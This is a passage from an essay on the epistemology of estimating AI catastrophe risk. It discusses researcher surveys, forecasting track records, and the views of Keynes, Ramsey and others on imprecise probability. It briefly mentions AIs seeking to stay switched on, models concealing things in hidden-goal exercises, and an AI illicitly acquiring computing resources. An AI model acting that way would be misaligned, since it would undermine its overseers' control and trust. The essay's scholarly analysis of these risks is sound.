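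Field suspects that some scepticism comes from ignorance of safety research. Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the idea better were less inclined to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The correlation may also arise because people learn the term by joining a community that is already worried. Similarly, people who know what a "trine" is are more likely than others to believe in astrology, but that isn't evidence for astrology. The safety researchers knew somewhat less about the harder machine-learning concepts, so each side can accuse the other of lacking the relevant expertise.

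Field also randomly assigned each respondent one of four passages to read, ranging from a dramatic account of the near future to an ordinary news story. Their opinions hardly changed, and neither did those of the experts and superforecasters who argued for four months in the 2022 tournament.

Suppose that long immersion in one of these communities leaves people feeling that the chance of catastrophe is about 0.1%, and that immersion in the other leaves them feeling it is 20%. The two communities are judging the same event, so they cannot both be tracking its chance. A graduate with job offers from both would come to feel as his new colleagues did, however dangerous AI was, so an outsider could not tell from his years of immersion whether he had joined the community that was right.

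People also choose communities that suit their existing views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event, the audience put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average. By contrast, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

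One of the communities could still be right for good reasons. Field uses Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach, which starts from the faults of present systems, and a philosophical one, which reasons about very advanced systems. Followers of each may learn a lot about their own subject, but they disagree about which subject a catastrophe would fall under, and no catastrophe has happened from which either group could learn the answer. Seniority does not seem to resolve such disagreements. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, who were also divided about whether AI might soon build better AI at an ever faster rate.

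### Five per cent or ten

Someone might hope to recover what the whole field knows by asking enough of its members. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, got answers from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those they reached. They gave random subsets of them different questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

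| Cause in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Human extinction through loss of control of an AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high.

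Wording had larger effects on dates. The combined forecast gave machines an even chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every *occupation* by 2116. The even-chance date for tasks was about 17 years away when researchers named the year themselves, and about 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed years.

Grace and colleagues accept that these effects are evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. They add that the average of many noisy predictions can still be fairly accurate, and that medians of 5% and 10% are mostly consistent with each other. This is reasonable, since individual estimates range from almost zero to near certainty. But averaging doesn't remove errors that people share, including any caused by the wording of a question they all read.

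AI Impacts published the latest edition in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article about it, reports that the analysis used 1,580 responses. The median for the general question about AI advances doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

Most of the doubling in the median may come from people's preference for round numbers. If 49% of researchers say 10% or more and nearly everyone else says 5% or less, the median is about 5%. If a few of the lower group move up to 10%, the median jumps to 10%. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording. In the new edition, 51% did, with the three wordings combined.

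The median also depends on who answers. If 55% of respondents say 1% and 45% say 20%, the median is 1%. A sample with the reverse proportions would give a median of 20%, even if nobody had changed their mind. Portfolio notes that the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey.

AI researchers seem less alarmed when surveys ask other questions. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of researchers in another survey named existential risk as their greatest worry, compared with 11% who named malicious use. A person can consistently give extinction a 10% chance and worry more about fraud, but a journalist could use either survey to say what "AI researchers believe". Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher,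 regretted taking part in one of the AI Impacts surveys. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions did not specify a mechanism for extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it is important to know whether most researchers consider the risk a concern.

A survey is a strange way to look for collective tacit knowledge, because it asks each member to state what supposedly no member can state. If AI researchers share a sense of danger, it may be clearer from which experiments they would be ashamed to run without safeguards. That would reveal what they find alarming, but it would not give a figure for the probability of a catastrophe.

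*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The models are fluent in the field's language, and their 10% matches the latest median from the surveyed researchers. But if the field had spent years writing that the risk was 1%, the models would probably have answered 1%. They may even have picked up the 10% figure from reports of the surveys. Since developers train their models on much of the same text, the 241 answers may amount to only a few independent ones.

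### Whether anyone would heed a warning

The engineer's friend might learn more from a retired civil servant. She knows nothing about neural networks, but she has spent thirty years watching officials receive warnings, and she has a feel for which ones they act on. This is knowledge of social life, where Collins's case for collective knowledge is strongest. It also rests on many past cases, since governments and companies receive warnings all the time, and the people who work there see which ones are heeded.

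Governments have acted on some warnings much faster than others. A British factory inspector reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain did not ban the last kind of asbestos until 1999. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and governments agreed to limit the chemicals responsible two years later. A historian can list some of the differences between the two cases, such as that only a few companies made the chemicals. Someone who has worked in government may also sense which case a new warning resembles before she can say why.

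Her knowledge bears on real steps toward an AI catastrophe, since many routes to one require people to ignore signs of trouble or to hand important decisions to systems they do not trust. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, most of the national-security professionals surveyed put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing AI leadership. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, cites an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults. In it, 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

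Companies have at least responded to warnings in words. After an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives, Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was open to slowing down, and Amodei publicly called for slower development, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. The civil servant would know that being open to slowing down is different from slowing down, and that people can tell a pollster humanity may perish without having to act on it. She might also have seen such statements turn out to be the first sign of a real change of policy.

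Suppose the civil servant persuades the engineer that the probability of people ignoring a clear warning is 80%, rather than the 50% the engineer had assumed. If every route to catastrophe in the engineer's estimate involves an ignored warning, that estimate should rise from 15% to 24%. Someone who made the same assumption about warnings but started at 0.5% should rise to 0.8%. The civil servant has given both of them good advice, but their estimates still differ by a factor of 30.

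The civil servant's knowledge may also go out of date, just as Collins's speaker falls behind once she stops talking to other people. AI could change the institutions the civil servant knows. If officials come to rely on AI systems to decide which warnings reach them, her thirty years of watching officials read their own post will be a poorer guide to what they do next.

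## The view that no tacit knowledge can support a number here

A minister could learn something from each of the engineer, a superforecaster and the retired civil servant. But if he then restricted AI development because the risk was 15%, a company that lost money by it would ask where the 15% came from, and he could only say that an experienced person had felt it was about right. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology that nobody can give a better answer.

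Their claim is about public policy. They don't object to academic forecasting of AI risk, and they allow that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. But a democratic government owes people reasons when it limits their freedom, and they think it should not limit that freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The engineer could agree with all of this and still use her 15% estimate to decide where she works.

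### Induction, deduction and guesswork

Narayanan and Kapoor know of three ways to convince a sceptic of a probability, one of which is induction from past cases. They say that an insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it uses for comparison, which is good enough for selling insurance. Choosing comparison cases is harder for political events. Tetlock has pointed out that Greece leaving the euro would have been unprecedented, but it would also have been a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement and a forced currency conversion, all of which have happened before.

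People have tried to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can learn nothing from these cases about whether people can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. That is a little too strong, since what happened to species that met a more capable one is surely some reason for concern. But they are right that it isn't enough to determine a probability, and they accept that this case differs from the others only in degree.

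Another way to estimate a probability is to deduce it from a theory. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can do this because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon, and the rest of the man's behaviour is predictable. Scientists can do something similar for asteroids, using data from nuclear weapons tests to help calculate how large an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. For AI, researchers have guessed how much computation the human brain performs and assumed that a machine would need about as much to match it. Even if they are right, their estimate doesn't show whether people could control the machine.

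That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They acknowledge that people often cannot explain their intuitive reasoning, even when it is sound. But they think an intuition still needs past cases or a theory behind it. In their view, calling an estimate subjective only excuses the forecaster from stating that basis.

This view seems right about most tacit knowledge. The amnesic card players could not have described a reference class, but they had one, because they had seen hundreds of cards followed by rain or sunshine. Learning from experience without being able to say what one has learned is still induction, and it requires cases to learn from, even if the learner has forgotten them.

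Narayanan and Kapoor give three reasons why a good track record cannot justify trusting a forecast of AI extinction when listeners cannot inspect the reasoning behind it. The forecasts would take too long to check, the event is too unlike anything on which a forecaster has been scored, and scores barely show whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. They illustrate the second reason with a forecaster who is excellent at calling elections and announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Her record on elections would not justify preparing for aliens. They support the third reason with a calculation.

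### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Suppose that two forecasters, F and G, answer questions about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Assume, very generously, that both know every true probability. F always reports it, and G does the same unless it is below 1%, when she says 1%, even if the event has one chance in a million. F is the better forecaster, but how many forecasts must each make before F has a 95% chance of getting the better score?

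Narayanan and Kapoor say that F and G would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score. The logarithmic score is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is better. Someone who gave 1% to an event that occurs scores 4.6, and someone who gave it 0% scores infinity, which no later forecasts can offset.

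The numbers are so large because F's advantage is so small. When an event's true probability $p$ is below G's floor $\varepsilon$, her expected Brier score is worse than F's by $(\varepsilon - p)^2$. Averaged over all the questions, F's lead is

$$\int_0^{\varepsilon} (\varepsilon - p)^2 \, dp = \frac{\varepsilon^3}{3}$$

or about 0.00000033 per question when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. Under the logarithmic score, the lead is about $\varepsilon^2/4$, or 0.000025. Luck moves the score on a single question by far more, typically by about 0.2 under the Brier rule and 0.5 under the logarithmic one.

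However, F and G are answering *different* questions in this set-up. F might simply get harder ones. A forecaster who knows that an event has a 50% chance still scores 0.25 on it under the Brier rule, while one who knows that an event has a 1% chance averages about 0.01. Most of the forecasts are needed to average out this kind of luck, and an organiser can remove it by giving both forecasters the same questions. The results are very different:

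| Score | Different questions | Same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | about 2 billion | about 100,000 |
| Brier | about 2 trillion | about 100,000 |

(Narayanan and Kapoor's figure for the logarithmic score is lower than 2 billion because they worked out how the answer grows as the floor shrinks and left out the constant factors.)

On the same questions, F and G get identical scores whenever the true probability is 1% or more. Of 100,000 questions, only about 1,000 have a true probability below 1%, and about five of those events happen. So an organiser who asked only about events to which G gives 1% could tell the two apart with roughly 1,000 questions, which a large tournament could manage.

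There is also a simpler check that needs no rival forecaster. If someone gives 1% to each of 299 independent events, and she is right, the chance that none of them happens is

$$0.99^{299} \approx 4.95\%$$

If none of the 299 events happens, a statistician who uses the usual 5% threshold will reject her 1% estimate. The events G puts at 1% have a true probability of 0.5% on average, and at least one of 299 would happen 78% of the time, so the check would often miss G's error. But Narayanan and Kapoor worry about people who say 1% when the truth is one in a million, and those people would almost certainly fail the check.

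So they are wrong to call systematic overestimation of rare events "empirically undetectable". An organiser could test for this by collecting 299 forecasts about whether particular volcanoes will erupt this year or particular small banks will fail, though she would have to choose banks unlikely to fail together. But she cannot collect 299 chances of human extinction. Even checking the engineer's 15% would require 19 independent cases, which would take 1,900 years if 15% were the risk in every century.

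The same arithmetic is a reason not to treat 1% as a modest figure for anything one cannot rule out. Someone who gives 1% to each of 299 independent disaster scenarios must accept a 95% chance that at least one comes true. The Reflective Altruism blog post *Epistemics* criticises writers who give surprising claims a nontrivial probability without substantial new evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that logarithmic scoring inflates forecasts. The penalty for saying 0% is unlimited if the event happens, so they think an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of her range. But suppose she thinks the event's chance is equally likely to be 2% or one in a million. Her best report is the average, about 1%, which is also her actual credence, so the score doesn't inflate her forecast. She would use the same average to bet on a draw from one of two urns with those chances if she didn't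 know which urn it was.

Their case therefore depends much less on the calculation than on the election forecaster and the aliens. A person who passed the 299-event check on volcanoes and banks would have shown that she can recognise a 1% chance in those two fields. She might be just as good with AI, but her record would not show whether she was.

Tetlock himself concedes much of this. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) answer a different group of critics, who said that forecasting tournaments are useless for extreme events. They reply that the tournaments were never meant for such events, and that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the tournaments' methods to help less as events become rarer, and eventually not at all. They add that nobody knows how rare an event has to be before that happens, because nobody has tested it.

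### Evidence that both sides expected

A 2026 essay, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, argues that even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power could not get a definite probability of an AI catastrophe from the evidence about AI. The essay calls a probability "canonical" if every reasonable scientific framework would give about the same value on the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid impact is canonical because astronomers keep making observations that bear on it. The record of AI so far fits theories that predict catastrophe about as well as theories that predict safety, so the chance of an AI catastrophe is not canonical.

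For example, suppose the engineer has a gloomy colleague and a cheerful one, who take only two theories seriously. On one theory the chance of a catastrophe is 50%, and on the other it is 1%. The gloomy colleague gives the first theory a 90% chance of being true and the cheerful one gives it 10%. Their probabilities of a catastrophe are then

$$0.9 \times 50\% + 0.1 \times 1\% \approx 45\%$$

$$0.1 \times 50\% + 0.9 \times 1\% \approx 6\%$$

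If everything they have seen was equally probable under both theories, its likelihood ratio is 1 and neither should change their estimate. If they saw something 100 times as probable under the safe theory as under the other, their estimates should fall to about 5% and 1%, and most of their disagreement would be gone.

New evidence can even widen the disagreement between the two colleagues. If a company releases a model that finds many unknown security flaws, the gloomy colleague may see a dangerous ability, while the cheerful one sees a tool that will help people fix their software. The essay models such a disagreement as a random walk, which may take a very long time to reach agreement or never reach it.

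This is a serious problem for the engineer. Her feel for AI systems, however good, is a feel for how they behave now. If both theories predict that behaviour, she cannot use that feel to work out which theory is true.

The essay assumes that the two theories fit the evidence equally well. Its mathematics shows what follows if the likelihood ratio stays near 1, but whether it does depends on facts about AI. The essay also claims that a thousand years of safe AI might not settle the matter. This could be true only if the gloomy theory makes no prediction about when to expect a catastrophe. If that theory gives a 50% chance of catastrophe in each century, and the safe theory 1%, a thousand quiet years would favour the safe theory by more than 900 to 1.

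Ratios close to 1 can also have a large effect when combined. Ten independent observations with a ratio of 1.2 each would raise someone's probability from 5% to about 25%, though the colleagues would have to agree that each one favours the gloomy theory.

The essay's remedy is for rival camps to agree beforehand on an event that must come before any catastrophe, and on the direction in which it would shift their views. Its example is an AI system that illicitly acquires $100 million of computing resources by itself. This is sensible, but participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study looked for similar questions, and even one of their best would hardly have narrowed the gap between the camps.

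A second argument in the essay concerns some people's definition of an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Nobody could confirm in any finite time that a loss was permanent, because humanity might recover later. This is a good reason for the engineer to choose an event that somebody could in principle check, such as fewer than 5,000 people being alive in 2100, and the argument no longer applies once she does.

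### A planet that had never been hit

One reader of the essay objected with a story about an Earth-sized planet that has never been struck by a meteor. Its inhabitants see through their telescopes that one the size of the Moon is heading straight for them. It would be crazy for them to call their chance of extinction unknowable, because they know physics and geology and can work out what happens when something that big hits a planet.

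The essay's author agrees, and replies that although the event is unprecedented for the aliens, they know the mechanism from watching gravity act on other things, and new observations of the meteor will make their estimates converge. People who disagree about AI, by contrast, disagree about the mechanism itself. The reader also argued that the everyday world contains more than enough evidence about algorithms, economics and politics for an ideal reasoner to settle the question. The author answers that unlimited computing power would let such a reasoner extract all the information in the evidence, but would not supply evidence that distinguishes the theories.

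The story refutes the view that an event needs precedents before it can have a probability, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't hold that view. They accept deduction from a good theory and use asteroids as their own example. The author's reply leaves open whether people might one day understand AI as well as the aliens understand gravity.

The aliens' knowledge is explicit, however, and tacit knowledge probably could not have supported the same prediction. Suppose one of them is a hunter who has thrown spears all his life and can tell at a glance where a spear will land. He looks at the meteor's path and feels sure that it will hit. He may be right. But he learned on spears, which fly for a few seconds through air, and only a physicist can tell him that the same laws govern the meteor and what allowances to make. With a theory, people can judge how far an expert's feel for familiar cases extends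 to a new one, but the engineer has no theory of AI as good as the physicist's theory of motion.

### Alexander's defence of the numbers

The blogger Scott Alexander has for years defended assigning probabilities to events that happen only once. His Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) collects his arguments.

One reason to give a number is that numbers are clearer than words. If a team of experts tells a space agency that people are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050, the agency will want to know whether they mean as unlikely as reaching Pluto or as unlikely as reaching another galaxy. It might act differently if the chance is 5% than if it is 25%. The experts could answer a series of questions about what they meant, but giving a number is easier.

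Another is that giving a probability does not imply that it rests on any particular amount of information. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, for a coin that you know is biased when you have no idea which way, and for an unknown process whose two outcomes a stranger has labelled "heads" and "tails" at random. Alexander compares this to the word "no". He would say no if you asked him whether vaccines cause autism or whether drinking monkey blood does, although he has dozens of excellent studies behind the first answer and almost nothing behind the second. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence he has can ask.

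Alexander bases his most ambitious argument on a group of successful forecasters called Samotsvety. Suppose they give a 17% chance that a president will be impeached. Events they rate at 17% happen about 17% of the time. Other good forecasters would reach roughly the same figure, it changes sensibly with the news, and an oil trader who relied on it would do better than one who picked a number at random. Alexander thinks a number with these properties should be called the chance of the event. If someone objects on philosophical grounds, he is happy to call it a "shmrobability", as long as people use it in the same way. His own number for AI destroying all humans before 2100 is 20%.

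But the 20% lacks the properties that made the 17% special. Nobody can check how often the extinctions Samotsvety forecasts happen. Practised forecasters do not converge on 20% or any other figure. People disagree about whether the news should raise or lower it, and no trader can find out whether he would have done better with another figure. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* similarly replies that a useful probability is one "the world can correct". Its example is from 1662, when the London merchant John Graunt calculated from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Anyone could repeat his sums, and the next year's records would have exposed a bad mistake.

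Cosmos Institute goes too far when it complains that no outcome could show a 30% chance of doom to be wrong, because no single outcome could refute a 30% chance of rain either. The important difference is that a forecaster can make hundreds of forecasts about rain.

Alexander agrees that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about Mars or impeachment, but he thinks a probability is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion. He argues that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, and that people find this absurd because they know most technologies have not destroyed the world. He is right about why they find it absurd, and that knowledge is why nobody starts from nothing. The 50% is harder to defend. It made sense for the unknown process because the stranger assigned the labels at random, but nobody assigned "AI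 destroys the world" and "AI does not" at random. A person who listed three outcomes, that AI destroys the world, improves it or leaves it much the same, could just as reasonably say a third.

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with probabilities for unique events. They object that these particular probabilities are unreliable and unjustified, which could in theory change. Alexander's argument therefore gives the engineer a good reason to say "15%" rather than "fairly unlikely", since the number tells her friend more exactly what she thinks, but it doesn't give her friend a reason to agree with her.

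Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She says that numbers help people see why they disagree. In her example, one person puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. The first gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and the second gives it 80%. The attack then happens, so the first person is much more surprised and moves to one in a thousand, while the second moves only to 10.2%.

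The first person cannot consistently raise her estimate that far. If she gave the attack a 1% chance, then even if a catastrophe required such an attack, her estimate could rise only a hundredfold when one happened, to one in 10,000. The mistake helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the two people had said "negligible" and "worrying". Putting numbers on tacit judgments lets others check whether the judgments are consistent with one another, though not whether they are accurate.

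### Telling who knows

An argument about what governments can justify doesn't rule out that the engineer knows something. Her 15% might depend on how dangerous AI is, even though nobody else can tell whether it does. That may well be true of one of the many people who give such figures.

But she has no track record on catastrophes, so she can't check her judgment any better than her friend can. She can't rely on how sure she feels either, since the stock picker with a lucky streak feels as sure as the nurse. Narayanan and Kapoor aim their argument at governments, but much of it therefore applies to her private judgment too. She has to act on some estimate of the risk when she chooses a job, and 15% may be the best she can do. But she isn't justified in thinking that she can tell 15% from 5% when her colleagues cannot.

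Before the event, others can identify people who know about the ingredients of a catastrophe. Exercises with hidden goals would show whether the engineer can tell when a model is concealing something, and the civil servant could predict which of next year's warnings officials will act on. Hickman suggests tracking who is consistently wrong about AI progress, and Narayanan and Kapoor also think forecasts of AI milestones are worth scoring. But two people could pass all these tests and still put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.5% and 15%, because none of the tests covers the step from the ingredients to the catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to how worried people were.

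It is easier to identify people whose figures deserve little weight. Someone who has given 1% to 299 unrelated events, none of which happened, probably uses 1% to mean "I doubt it". Someone whose estimates for the parts of a catastrophe contradict her estimate for the whole has made a mistake. Someone who says exactly 0% is claiming to have ruled out every route, including those nobody has thought of. Removing such people from a list of experts would improve it, but those left would still give a wide range of figures, and we currently have no test for deciding which of them to believe.

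This applies to low figures as much as to high ones. Narayanan and Kapoor examine only why forecasters might overestimate the risk. They say that the burden of proof lies on people who want to restrict others' freedom, and that high estimates are being used to justify restrictions. That is a reasonable rule for governments, though someone who thinks that AI companies are imposing a danger on everyone else would put the burden on the companies. Either way, a rule about who has to persuade whom does not make a low number better grounded than a high one.

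Hickman also points out that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and she asks by how much. They could answer that they are claiming only that the risk would rise, not by how much. But Tetlock and colleagues argue that anyone who decides which dangers to prepare for is relying on "tacit probability judgments", whether or not they write them down. A government cannot prepare for every imaginable disaster. If it spends money on pandemics and none on alien invasions, it has judged pandemics to be more likely or easier to prevent, and usually both.

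They ask what a prudent American president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised his probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%, and whether seeing the briefers' past scores would have made him more likely to act. He could have had such scores, at least for smaller outbreaks. The minister deciding about AI cannot get them for anyone who advises him on the chance of extinction. If he sends all the advisers away and carries on as before, he will be relying on his own sense, also unscored, that the danger is small enough to accept.

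## The view that tacit knowledge supports something weaker than a single number

The minister might learn more from the engineer by asking her for something less precise than a single number. He could ask whether AI has become more dangerous over the past year, whether the chance of a catastrophe is at least 1%, or what range of figures she would defend. On this view, grounds that she cannot put into words may justify a comparison, a range or a warning even if they do not justify "15%". Similarly, the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch could not quantify their concern but were sure that cold made a launch more dangerous.

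### Probabilities without numbers

Keynes held that a probability is a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, but he did not require people to be able to describe that relation. In *Probability in Relation to the Theory of Knowledge*, Keynes (1921) discusses people who pass from one proposition to another without being able to say what relation they have perceived between them. He calls what they gain "uncompleted knowledge". He is inclined to believe that if such a step is legitimate, a suitable relation exists whether or not the person is aware of it. He also allows that some people may have more logical intuition than others. Keynes could therefore have accepted that the engineer had unspoken grounds, but he would have asked why she thought they yielded a number.

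Many writers before Keynes had assumed that every state of belief has a number, even if nobody can find out what it is. A chapter in *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes* mentions Jeremy Bentham's proposal for a scale on which witnesses in court could mark how certain they were.

Keynes argues against this assumption in *A Treatise on Probability* with the example of someone about to go for a walk. The barometer is high, which suggests fine weather, but the clouds are black. Keynes denies that rain must be more likely than not, less likely than not, or exactly as likely as not. There may be no fact about how far one sign offsets the other. Whether to take an umbrella is then arbitrary, and he advises the walker not to waste time debating it.

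Keynes compares probability to similarity. Suppose we want to match a book bound in red morocco leather. Books in blue morocco and red calfskin are both better matches than one in blue calfskin. But there may be no answer to which of those two is the better match, because the first shares the book's leather and the second its colour.

Keynes thought that some probabilities have numerical values. Peden (2021), in *Probability and arguments*, sets out Keynes's conditions for this, which a fair die meets. The possible results exclude one another, have the same logical form and cannot be divided further, and the evidence favours none of them, so each has a probability of 1/6. In other cases we can say only that one probability is higher than another, or that it is greater than zero. Some pairs of probabilities cannot be ranked at all.

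Yann LeCun ranks AI doom as much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, but if Keynes is right, the evidence may not settle which is more probable, because the evidence about the two dangers is of very different kinds. The engineer has a better basis for comparing this year's models with last year's, because she has read transcripts from both. If the new models conceal more and are otherwise the same, she can call them more dangerous without giving either a number. If they conceal more but follow instructions better, she may, like the walker, be unable to say which is more dangerous.

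Keynes still held this view in 1938. In letters quoted in *Whither Keynesian probability* (Zappia 2016), he told his former pupil Hugh Townshend that on his theory probabilities "are not numerical", and that there were "millions of cases" in which a person could not even rank her options by preference.

### What a bet measures

Ramsey (1926), in *Truth and Probability*, doubted that anyone perceives Keynes's logical relations, because people agree so little about them. Everyone agrees that a coin has an even chance of landing heads, but nobody can say exactly what evidence that probability is relative to. A logical relation should be easiest to see in the simplest cases, yet nobody claims to be sure what probability "this is red" gives to "that is blue".

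Patrick Suppes notes in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief* that this argument is psychological and that hardly anyone now defends Keynes's view. Failing to perceive something is weak evidence that it isn't there, as the medical student learned from his first chest X-rays. But a surgeon can check whether a shadow on an X-ray is a scar, and nobody has a comparable way to check for one of Keynes's relations.

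Ramsey proposed to measure degrees of belief instead. He thought the strength of a belief lies in how far a person would act on it. He rejected the idea that strong beliefs come with strong feelings, because people feel almost nothing about what they take for granted.

His example is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks she knows the right road but could walk across the fields to ask someone. The more confident she is, the less far she will go. Let $r$ be the value to her of reaching the right place, $w$ the value of reaching the wrong one, and $f(d)$ the trouble of walking a distance $d$ to ask. If she doesn't ask, she can expect $pr + (1-p)w$, where $p$ is her degree of belief that she is on the right road. If she asks, she is sure to arrive and gets $r - f(d)$. At the greatest distance she would walk, the two are equal, so

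$$p = 1 - \frac{f(d)}{r - w}$$

If the right place is worth 10 to her and the wrong one is worth nothing, and she would put up with trouble worth at most 2, her degree of belief is 80%. She may never have thought of that number, but we can infer it from her behaviour.

Bets work in the same way, and Ramsey considered them "fundamentally sound" as a measure, though inexact, because some people enjoy gambling, an extra pound matters less to the rich, and the offer of a bet may change someone's mind. His more general method replaces money with whole possible worlds. It assumes that for any value, there is a world with that value in which the event happens. This is reasonable for rain, since a wet day can be as good as a dry one, but much less reasonable for human extinction.

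Ramsey did not work out the full mathematics of his theory because he thought doing so would be like "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two".

Suppose someone overcomes these difficulties and finds, from the jobs the engineer turns down and the pay she gives up, that her credence is 15%. This would show that she has a definite credence, but not that her evidence supports 15%.

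Keynes had made a similar point about insurers. An underwriter at Lloyd's will name a premium for almost anything, but he only needs to be confident that the premium exceeds the risk. If he charges 20% to insure a missing ship, he must think the chance that it has sunk is below 20%. He does not need to decide whether that chance is 5% or 10%, and even if he does, the evidence may not favour his choice.

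If the engineer gives a catastrophe 15%, Ramsey's rules require her to give 85% to there being none, but 40% and 60% would be just as consistent. After Ramsey died in 1930, Keynes conceded that Ramsey had shown the calculus of probabilities to be a set of rules for keeping one's beliefs consistent, but added that he had not quite succeeded in distinguishing rational degrees of belief from belief in general. *Keynes on Ramsey on Probability* (2014) reproduces the passage. The engineer's friend wants to know whether her credence is rational as well as consistent, and he cannot learn that from her bets.

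### A range of admissible probabilities

Many philosophers now call a state of mind like that of Keynes's walker an imprecise credence. Someone with an imprecise credence has a range of probabilities, all admissible given her evidence, and no reason to prefer any one of them. This differs from being unsure which number is right, since there may be no right number.

Suppose the dam inspector thinks the chance that a dam will fail this winter is somewhere between 1% and 10%, and can say no more. A failure would cost £50 million. The owner could prevent it by draining the reservoir, at a cost of £2 million. Draining is worth the money if

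$$p \times 50 > 2, \qquad \text{that is, if } p > 4\%$$

Some of the admissible probabilities are above 4% and some are below it, so the range does not settle the decision. The owner could plan for the worst admissible case and drain the reservoir. He could also drain it based on the midpoint, 5.5%, but he would then be back to using a single number, which the inspector did not give him. Or he could decide that a range starting at 1% does not justify spending £2 million. The inspector's knowledge does not determine which of these options the owner should choose.

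With other costs, the same range would be enough to decide. If draining cost £300,000, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.6%. Every figure in the range is higher than that, so the owner should drain the reservoir. If draining cost £6 million, the probability would have to be above 12%, which is higher than any figure in the range, so he should not drain it.

Ranges also help explain how someone can know that a danger has grown without knowing how large it was. Suppose the inspector finds a new leak, of a kind three times as likely in a dam that is going to fail as in one that is not. She should triple the odds for every figure in her range. Her range of 1% to 10% then becomes about 3% to 25%, which is wider, but every figure in it has gone up.

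The ends of a range often don't need to be exact. In the dam example, the owner who can drain the reservoir for £300,000 needs to know only that the lower end is above 0.6%. Someone might object that a range needs two numbers, and that if the engineer cannot defend 15%, it is hard to see how she could defend "between 5% and 40%" rather than "between 3% and 50%". That is a fair objection to anyone who treats the ends as exact.

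The engineer can make her range too wide. If she accepts every figure between 0 and 100%, she cannot be wrong, but she also can't learn from new evidence. However strong the evidence is, some of her starting figures are so close to zero that they will stay close to zero, and others will stay close to 100%.

### A die with three unseen sides

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) suggests asking experts for more than a probability. He asks the reader to imagine having seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, and to consider how likely a star is.

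She might answer 1/3, because one of the three sides she has seen has a star. If asked how strongly her evidence supports a star, she might say 1/6, because she knows of only one star among the six sides. If asked how probable a star could be, she might say 4/6, because all three unseen sides could also have stars. Lohn calls the 1/6 her Belief and the 4/6 her Plausibility. They differ because she has not seen three of the sides, and they would be equal if she had.

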